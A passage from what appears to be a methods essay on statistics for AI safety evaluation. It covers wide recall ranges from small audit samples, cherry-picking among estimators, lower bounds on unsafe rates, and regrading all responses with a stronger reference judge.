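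Even with the right labels, the range can be too wide. Suppose the team labels 50 of model B's unsafe responses and finds that the proxy caught 5. B's recall is probably between 4% and 21%. Even if the team knows the specificity exactly, B's corrected unsafe rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.4%. Publishing "1%" without that range would be misleading. The range is good enough for the decision if the release threshold is 5%, but the team needs more labels if it is 1%.

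When estimators disagree, the team may be tempted to publish the most favourable result. Fiedler advises choosing the method for its robustness and weakening the claim if the diagnostics are bad. Naming the estimator before looking at the results would make this advice easier to enforce.

A team that withholds the corrected rate can still publish the proxy's flagging rate, labelled as such, and its audit counts. It can also report a lower bound. Model A's 40 confirmed unsafe responses show that at least 0.4% of its 10,000 responses were unsafe, whatever the proxy's recall. Keeping the ranking, as Landesberg and Narayan do, is riskier in safety work. Their unhelpful system was last by a wide margin, whereas models A and B are equally unsafe and differ only in how well the proxy detects their failures.

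Often the simplest solution is to compute the final figure with the reference judge instead of the proxy. Grading all 10,000 responses with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $140 at the prices given earlier, which is less than 1,000 human labels would cost at the crowd-work rate. The result would still contain Fable's errors, and correcting them would require human labels and the same formulas. But a reference judge with a high J needs a much smaller correction, so calibration mistakes affect the corrected rate less.
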